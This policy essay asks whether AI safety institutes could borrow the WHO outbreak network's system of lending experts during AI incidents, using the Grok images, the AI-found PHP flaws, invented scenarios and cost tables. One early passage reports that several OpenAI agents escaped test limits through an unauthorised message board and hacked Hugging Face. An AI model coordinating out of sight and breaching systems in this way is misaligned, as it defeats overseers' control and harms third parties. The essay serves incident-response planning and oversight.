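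Borrowed experts could still have helped check whether xAI's restrictions worked and whether users could evade them by appearing to be in another country. A few testers could probably have done this remotely in a few days, and a ministry with no AI institute might have welcomed the help. Their work would have made enforcement more reliable, but only in countries that already had a relevant law.

Another incident, in July 2026, required more technical knowledge. Several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Specialists would need OpenAI's records to work out how the agents had coordinated and whether they might do it again.

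In September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking the government which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Expertise would have mattered much more in this case than in the Grok scandal, but experts could have used it only if the company had agreed to let them in or somebody had the power to make it do so.

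### Sharing incident data within 48 hours

Just Security's main proposal is a standing rapid response network of AI institutes. Its members would be bound to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from an AI system crossed a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements, similar to the hotlines between nuclear powers. When one regulator found a serious harm, its counterparts would be legally required to act as far as their own laws allowed. According to the commentary, governments could have these agreements working within months because they would not need a new treaty organisation.

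The data exchange would have done little about Grok. At its peak rate, the chatbot could have made more than 320,000 images in 48 hours, and by then governments would have learned mainly what they could already read in the news. The duty to act is more promising because it addresses the lack of authority. But it would bind each country only within its existing powers, so the countries with the weakest laws would still have to do the least. Just Security therefore suggests a minimum response that every signatory could manage.

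Sharing information quickly would help more when the danger is hidden, as SARS was while Guangdong's report went unshared. Similarly, an AI company, or the one institute with access to its model, might know about a dangerous failure long before anyone else.

The Just Security proposal would build this arrangement on the existing network, but their memberships would differ. It calls for India and China to take part, though neither is a member of the network, and its list of institutes omits Australia, Kenya and South Korea, which are members. Making the promise "binding" would also be a large step, because every commitment in the network's mission statement is optional. Most of the institutes have no regulatory powers, so their governments would have to make the promise for them.

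A duty to share data whenever harm crosses a border also needs a clearer trigger. Gomez and colleagues point to OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. These users live in many countries, so the harm crosses borders every day, and institutes would have to either send alerts constantly or ignore a serious harm.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common or severe a harm is. They would also group small incidents that have the same cause. Grouping matters for Grok because each image might rate only two or three on their five-point severity scale, but millions of them together do far more harm.

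They took another idea from the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. Their equivalents for AI are the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an AI system's help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Each would warrant an international response before anyone was harmed. Under California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, stolen weights count as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or damage to property.

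Gomez and colleagues tried their rules on ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. An alert means that other countries should share information or offer support, so it is the outcome closest to a GOARN request for assistance. The rules flagged the Grok case but not an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the paper classes as a near miss. Gomez and colleagues also chose and judged the cases themselves, so a fairer test would have outsiders apply the rules to incidents the designers had not seen.

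No trigger will work unless companies report incidents. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a national scheme in which AI companies define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency then works to contain the incident, and the companies strengthen their defences afterwards. Countries would need something like this before an international exchange could achieve much, because institutes can share only the data they receive.

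### Rapid-response teams and a secretariat

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) come closer to the idea of lending people. They recommend cross-border teams of technical experts who would diagnose a threat, advise governments and help stop it from getting worse. They compare these teams with the medical experts the WHO brings together during outbreaks, and think the AI institute network is the most likely home for them. No published proposal appears to name GOARN as a model for the institutes, so this comparison is probably the closest anyone has come. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, also draws lessons from public health, but uses the US government's own pandemic preparation as its example.

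Wilkinson and colleagues would start with allies, because they already trust each other and have agreements for sharing intelligence. This would make it easier to discuss a model's dangerous abilities. But it would exclude China, which a proposal in Just Security would include, and might also exclude countries such as Indonesia that use AI systems made elsewhere. The paper also doesn't settle who would pay the experts, cover their jobs at home or direct their work, which GOARN's founders had to decide before they could send anyone.

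One of the paper's case studies, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, shows why a team might need people from outside government. The malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking users' files for ransom. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the early response together, sharing information informally. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name.

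Expertise was the main thing missing in that case, and the person who supplied it didn't need a mandate or have to travel. But he worked for neither an institute nor a government, so a network that drew only on its members' staff might never have found him. The case was also lucky, because the flaw was already known and the fix was simple. An outsider would have much less to work with if an AI system were failing on a company's own servers.

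Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend that governments draft agreements before a crisis so they are ready to sign. These would include red lines, which are AI risks that governments agree in advance are unacceptable. Crossing one could activate a joint response. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) adds that records of real incidents could help governments decide where to draw these lines. A red line would give the teams a clear moment to start work, although countries would still have to agree that somebody had crossed it.

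Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a more modest reform before the network's first meeting. They wanted a small secretariat with permanent staff from the strongest institutes, probably the American and British ones, along with other staff who would rotate. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, and those with newer programmes would be associates. Companies, universities and international organisations could join particular projects as observers. China, or individual Chinese institutions, could take part without full membership.

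This plan was for routine cooperation, but parts of it would be useful in a crisis. A secretariat would give a country in trouble one place to call. Joint funding could pay for members that cannot afford to take part. The tiers might cause difficulty, though, if the harmed country were only an associate and needed information open only to core members.

*Safer together* compares three options for hosting the secretariat. If countries took turns to run it, they would share the work and the influence, but each handover would lose some knowledge and might fall in the middle of an emergency. A permanent office in one country would avoid these problems, but other members might see it as biased. The UN or the OECD could offer legal protection and a fairer way to share costs, but their procedures might slow the response. GOARN uses the third kind of arrangement, with the WHO as host, and its experience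 in West Africa suggests that the worry about delay is reasonable.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) examines how existing rules could support emergency plans. In China, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so officials should already know something about a model when it fails. China's national computer emergency team helped write the country's AI safety framework. That team may be a more natural partner in a crisis than a research institute, and so could cyber agencies elsewhere.

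In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give some early evidence on which of these preparations would matter most. They wrote scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber attacks. They then rated the abilities a government would need in each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules they used to set priorities. Most of the abilities also needed preparation before a crisis.

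The order changed when the research team counted only actions that would stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions often helped, but it would stop the crisis in just 4% of scenarios. Containing an AI system already in use would do so in 32%, more than any other action. This fits the Grok case, where only a change to the product stopped the images. The figures are very provisional because the team did the rating itself and had covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, none of them more than twice.

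### The case for keeping to measurement

NIST, the US institute's parent agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its aim in the network is to support technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promises to keep advocating for US interests. An emergency body with binding duties would fit poorly with that position, especially if China were a member. If the United States left, the network would lose a founding member and the government with the most direct influence over many of the leading AI companies.

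The members can also agree on measurement. Ten governments with very different views on regulation have settled how an evaluator should score a test and report its uncertainty. They would find it much harder to agree on when to switch off a company's product, and the technical work might suffer if every meeting became an argument about that.

The institutes' relations with companies are another reason for caution. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing companies' confidential information across the whole network, because some of it could help others build dangerous systems and members differ in how well they protect secrets. Companies that volunteer information to the British or American institute might share less if they expected it to reach nine other governments. The EU's AI office is also a regulator, so a company might worry that information it gave an institute for testing would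 be used in an enforcement case. A crisis role could therefore reduce the access to companies that makes the institutes' help valuable.

This argument is strongest against a network that gives orders or shares everything with everyone. It is weaker against a list of emergency contacts or an agreed form for requesting a tester, since neither would require a company to disclose anything or a government to regulate. Two members could also arrange help between themselves without involving the other eight. Members already have some basis for this, because *Safer together* describes staff exchanges as an important part of cooperation between pairs of institutes.

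Measurement may be useful preparation for a crisis, just as earlier work on influenza helped the SARS laboratories cooperate. Testers who have compared methods in San Diego and Seoul should find it easier to interpret each other's results in an emergency. However, AI institutes would often have to request evidence from the company whose product had failed, while the SARS laboratories could get samples from hospitals that wanted an answer.

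## Which GOARN features would work for AI institutes

GOARN's methods of finding and lending experts are mostly easy to copy, but they would achieve much less for AI institutes if the borrowed experts had to wait for access to the failing model. A government that asks GOARN for help can usually give visiting experts access to what they need, because the patients, hospitals and samples are in its own country. An AI institute may have little for a borrowed expert to examine, since the model and the records of its use belong to a company, often a foreign one.

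### How an AI incident differs from an outbreak

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Anyone can try the public version of a model, but usually only the company can provide its logs or a version without safeguards. A GOARN mission needs the agreement of the expert, her employer, the WHO and the host country. Lending an AI expert would often also require the agreement of the company that controls the model, which may have the most to lose from an honest answer. Testers don't need that agreement to test a model whose weights the developer has published. They can download it at once, but so can attackers, and nobody can recall it.

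Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. More than 100 signatories of an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), called for every leading developer to do this and to let the evaluators examine serious incidents as well as models. Such access would be very useful in a crisis, but it might not extend to a tester whom Kenya's institute had borrowed that week.

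Much of the expertise is in the companies that build the models. The engineers who built a model can probably explain a failure faster than anyone else, but their employer may lose sales if they call it dangerous, while a rival's engineers have the opposite incentive. GOARN has less of this problem because few of its partners gain or lose money depending on how serious an outbreak is. AI institutes could adopt the open letter's rule that evaluators should not belong to a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on what they find. Company engineers could still explain the system and run tests on request, but someone else would interpret the results.

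Some of the work would also require security clearance. A test of whether a model can help people attack a power station may contain instructions for attacking one. Adan and colleagues thought it might be best for institutes to share methods for such tests only where their governments already exchange intelligence. Four of the network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so that restriction could limit the pool to experts from four countries, even before accounting for availability. Vetting can take months, whereas a GOARN expert can complete her UN security courses online after a country has chosen her.

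AI incidents may also move much faster than outbreaks. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about three-quarters of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Even a GOARN team that left on the day of the request, as one did for Uganda in 2000, would still have been travelling when the attempts reached that level.

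AI testers can often work from their own desks, without flights, visas or quarantine. They would have to travel mainly when a company or government would show sensitive material only in a secure room.

### Requests, members and contacts

GOARN can act as soon as a country asks, without waiting for anyone to declare an emergency, and AI institutes should copy that. A health ministry's request comes with permission to enter its hospitals, but an institute can't give permission on a company's behalf. The institute should therefore also send its request to the company and to the institute in the company's home country, which is the most likely to have a working relationship with the company.

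Institutes should also be free to offer help before anyone asks, as the WHO is. The British institute tests some models before their release, so it might know that one has a dangerous ability when the country most at risk has no reason to ask for help.

Institutional membership works in GOARN because an employer can vouch for its staff, pay them and discipline them. AI institutes can do the same, but there are only ten of them, and government bodies cannot always lend staff. Of the 15 government organisations that answered the survey by Parry and colleagues, eight said they could take part in deployments, two said they could not and five were unsure.

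The network should therefore keep institutions as its members but draw on a wider pool in emergencies. Universities, independent evaluators, national laboratories and cyber agencies could agree to lend people without getting a vote in the network. The researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack would still have been outside this pool, so institutes might also keep a few independent specialists under contract.

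Named focal points are the easiest feature to copy. Each AI institute should name two people, so that one can always be reached. It should let either of them lend a tester for up to five days without asking anyone else, to avoid the slow approvals that delay some GOARN partners. A director could reasonably grant this power in advance for five days of remote work, but would be much less likely to grant it for the six weeks abroad that GOARN often requests.

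A standard request form is also worth copying, but one for AI would need to identify the model and its version, the decision officials face, their deadline, the access they already have and any clearance the work requires. The form should be easier to write because the members have agreed on how to describe tests and report uncertainty.

The form could also include a simple severity scale. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes Chinese guidelines that sort incidents involving generative AI services into four levels. China is not a member of the network, but its officials have already had to decide how to distinguish minor incidents from emergencies.

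The first question on the form should be whether any member has already tested the model. If one has, a phone call may be enough, provided the company lets that member discuss the results. GOARN can rarely take this shortcut, because a new outbreak needs its own investigation even when the disease is familiar.

### Who pays, who coordinates and who hosts

GOARN's rule that the lender keeps paying the expert's salary should suit AI institutes, because they are public agencies and experts who work remotely can be lent for short periods. Suppose a tester costs her employer $200,000 a year, or about $800 per working day. A five-day loan then costs $4,000 and a six-week loan $24,000. Institutes can copy the rule for short loans between governments. For longer loans, and for any loan from a university or independent evaluator, a common fund should reimburse the lender so that it can pay someone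 to do the absent tester's work.

GOARN's permanent team in Geneva has had about seven new operations a year on average, so its staff get regular practice. The AI institute network has announced no emergency operations, and a similar team might wait a long time for work. The network would do better to employ a few coordinators to organise exercises and keep agreements up to date, and to share emergency duty among its members. An office in Asia or Australia, one in Europe or Africa and one in North America could cover most of the day and night during their ordinary working hours.

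A neutral host is the hardest feature to reproduce. The WHO can coordinate GOARN because nearly every country belongs to it, it has offices in many of them, and the International Health Regulations give it a recognised role. No comparable body exists for AI. Ten governments that already work together can probably manage without one, so the network should keep Britain as coordinator for now. It would need to reconsider if its members wanted to work with China or regularly help countries outside the network. Relying on a host also carries risk, as the United States' departure from the WHO showed in GOARN's case.

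The members would still need some of what the WHO's contract provides, especially a clear line of command. They could sign standard terms in advance that make a borrowed tester answer to the institute that requested her. But GOARN's rule that the WHO must clear papers before publication is a poor model. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. A reasonable compromise would let the requesting government remove details that could help an attacker, but neither the government nor the company could alter the tester's conclusion.

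### Exercises and remote groups

AI institutes have less need than GOARN for courses that prepare people to work abroad. They also have some shared technical material, including the Engineering Playbook that the AI Security Institute had just released when members met in Seoul in July 2026.

AI institutes lack timed practice in responding to requests. Twice a year, the network could send an unannounced request, find a real tester, ask a real company for access and record how long each step took. Members would then have measured response times, which GOARN has never published, and would know which step to improve first.

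Remote working groups should be the main form of help. The SARS laboratories worked well together because each had its own equipment and could decide whether outsiders saw its data. AI institutes can meet both conditions. They could copy the rule on data almost word for word, so that if a member shared a finding with colleagues in Tokyo, those colleagues would need its permission to pass the finding to a regulator in Brussels.

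The laboratories also had samples to test, but AI institutes may not have equivalent access to a model. Ten institutes that can reach only the public version might waste much of their time repeating the same tests. Members would also need a secure way to share material. Adan and colleagues cite as a precedent the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering that helps national financial intelligence units exchange information securely.

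### An invented incident, step by step

Suppose a company releases a new model one morning. That afternoon, a security researcher claims online that the model can guide someone with little training through an attack on a water company's control systems. A small AI institute has 12 technical staff, none of whom knows such systems well, and its minister wants to know whether the claim is true.

The incident is invented, and all the times in the table are assumptions. The steps follow GOARN's procedure, except that they add company access and leave out travel.

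| Step | Nothing agreed beforehand | Agreements in place |
|---|---|---|
| The institute checks the claim and decides to ask for help | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| It writes and sends the request | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Focal points reply with names | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| The institute chooses an expert | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Her employer releases her | 48 hours | 1 hour |
| The parties settle confidentiality, conflicts of interest and clearance | 120 hours | 4 hours |
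| The company provides access | 168 hours | 24 hours |
| The expert tests the model and reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Total** | **456 hours (19 days)** | **114 hours (almost 5 days)** |

Without preparation, the slowest step is the company's decision to provide access, which takes a week. A roster would speed up finding and choosing the expert, but that takes only 30 hours, so even a perfect roster would shorten the response by less than 7%.

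The institute could save more time by asking the company for access on the first day, while it was still looking for an expert. Access would then be ready before the expert was, and the whole response would take 12 days instead of 19. The main delay would become the legal terms, most of which the institutes could have agreed on months earlier.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that access takes a week. A company confident in its model might give testers access the same evening, and one that expected a lawsuit might refuse. Nobody has published enough cases to say which response is more typical.

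Laws on reporting incidents might not help. Zhang and colleagues note that California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that the EU's code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In the invented case, nobody has attacked a water company yet, so the developer might conclude it has nothing to report.

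With agreements in place, testing is the slowest step. The institute can get a first answer sooner by trying the public version on Monday night. If the model gives usable help, the claim is largely right. A refusal is weaker evidence, because somebody may find a way around the safeguards. Either way, officials can warn water companies to check their defences while the tests continue. Five days is too long to wait before giving that warning, but it may be soon enough to decide whether to restrict the model.

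### When several institutes need help at once

In the invented incident the other nine institutes were free to help. They might not be, and a pool of ten can run out quickly. As an illustration, suppose that 40% of the institutes can lend someone at once, the share of surveyed GOARN partners that called themselves ready, and that half of those face the same emergency:

10 institutes × 40% = 4 able to lend

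4 × 50% = 2 still available

The true percentage for AI institutes could be higher or lower, but it matters less than how few institutes there are. The same calculation for GOARN's roughly 390 partners leaves 78.

The remaining two also need the right skills. If one institute in three employs a specialist in industrial control systems, and those that do are as likely as the others to be free to lend, there is a 44% chance that neither has one. Adding 30 outside institutions with the same characteristics would raise the number of available lenders to eight and reduce that chance to about 4%. This is the best argument for recruiting universities, laboratories and independent evaluators.

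The PHP flaws are a case of many governments facing the same danger on the same day. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that public bodies in Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and Denmark took services offline on 21 October. Banks and airlines in Japan did the same. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, issued an alert, *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, urging organisations to prepare for immediate updates. *Firms here should ‘act now’ to fix critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Chen and Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore's cybersecurity chief told organisations there to act at once. New Zealand, which is outside the AI institute network, also issued a warning (Xinhua, *New Zealand cyber agency urges immediate patching against PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

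Counting the United States, whose agencies also published alerts, at least six of the AI institute network's ten members were dealing with the flaws within about a day. If those members had kept their specialists at home, at most four others could have lent anyone, and 40% of four is fewer than two. National cyber agencies led the work, so the AI institutes' own testers may have been free. But if an AI system attacked software used everywhere, many members could need their own testers at once.

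Governments mostly wanted to know how easily attackers could use the flaws. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, which had planned for the fix before its release, said using them seemed harder than expected. But a researcher at the security company Tolmo said his team had built a working attack in less than a day. Official advice also differed, as *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The US National Security Agency recommended taking systems offline if their operators could not update them immediately, while the EU's cyber agency told organisations to consider isolating applications from public networks.

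A few specialists could have worked on that question for every government, because the same code behaves much the same in Tokyo and Paris. A sound analysis of a software flaw is useful everywhere, whereas an epidemiologist who traces contacts in one town does little for the next. Two available lenders could therefore be enough if ten countries had the same question, but would be far too few if each country needed someone to search its own networks for intruders.

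Extra experts would probably have been more useful before October. One of the flaws dated back to a 2024 security audit, and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said work on a fix had repeatedly stalled. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the developers disagreed about the safest solution, and the few who knew that part of the software well had many other duties. A government tester could not have replaced them at short notice, but she might have shown sooner how dangerous the flaw was, which would have given the developers a reason to prioritize it.

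Advance notice can also leak. AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reports that the security company Calif found the flaws on 1 August, 81 days before the fix, and that the White House learned of them the Friday before the fix was released. The next day, 17 October, an attacker tried to use them against a decoy system that Amazon runs to catch intruders. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about them. Every institute that receives an early warning adds people who might leak it, so the network should sometimes tell only two or three members until a fix is ready.

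The damage was real but smaller than many had feared. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported that US officials and researchers had confirmed successful attacks by 27 October. A day later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

The security researcher Troy Hunt doubted that the rapid response alone explained this outcome, because attackers could have taken over a huge number of neglected websites if the flaws had been easy to use (Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*). That seems right, and it suggests that demand for experts can peak well before anyone knows how serious an incident is. A network that lends experts will spend some of its effort on false or exaggerated alarms. It also needs a rule for choosing between requests, which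 GOARN's principles lack. It could first combine requests that raise the same question, then give priority to those involving danger to life, and then to those from institutes with no specialist of their own.

### A minimal design and its likely cost

The smallest version worth building would start with two focal points in each institute, a shared duty rota, a one-page request form and standard terms for five-day remote loans. The members would also keep a list, updated monthly, of perhaps 30 testers, with each person's skills, clearance and conflicts of interest.

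Agreements with companies would matter most. Each would specify how quickly the company must answer a request, which version of a model it would provide, where testers could use it and which governments could see the results. The institutes should negotiate together, because a leading developer has little reason to sign ten different contracts and a small institute could offer little in return on its own. The institutes might begin with companies that have already committed to admitting outside evaluators.

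No published proposal for the network appears to include a budget. The figures below are assumptions, based on the same $200,000 salary.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | Four staff | $800,000 |
| Duty pay for focal points | 20 people at $10,000 each | $200,000 |
| Two exercises | 180 person-days at $800 | $144,000 |
| Repaying lenders | 200 person-days at $800 | $160,000 |
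| Secure communications and occasional travel | Lump sum | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,804,000** |

That is about 2% of the annual funding of Britain's institute. The estimate leaves out lawyers' time, security vetting and the computing power that large tests need, so the cost could easily be two or three times as high. Even then, ten governments could afford it. They would find it harder to give up their best testers during an emergency. The repayment fund would not help much, because money can't quickly replace a specialist whom every institute wants.

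The parts of the network could start at different times. Members could exchange contacts and agree on the form within weeks, and run a first exercise soon afterwards. Vetting and company agreements might take a year. In the meantime, members could still share results they were free to discuss and help each other test public versions of models.

### Whether companies would still decide the outcome

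This design would mostly help find experts faster, but a shortage of experts may not be the main problem. Companies would still decide who could examine their models, and usually whether to change or withdraw them. In the scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues rated, containing the AI system would stop far more crises than mobilising institutions would. The outcome of the Grok case also depended on legal powers rather than technical skill. A lending scheme might even do harm if it led ministers to think they were prepared and delay passing the laws they needed. The British institute could help its colleagues by telephone without a new scheme.

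This objection is partly correct. Borrowed testers cannot shut down a model, and governments should not treat a list of experts as a substitute for the power to do so. But ministers who have that power still need to know when to use it, and a small institute may be unable to tell them. Asking Britain for help works only if its testers are free and the terms a company accepted beforehand allow them to discuss what they know.

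The exercises would also be a fairly inexpensive way to test the objection. If companies took a week to answer a practice request, governments would find out before a real crisis and could respond with legislation. If the leading developers refused to sign access agreements, the network should keep the contact list and the request form, which cost almost nothing, and drop the rest. Its members would do better to seek legal powers to inspect a dangerous model than to recruit more testers who could not access it.
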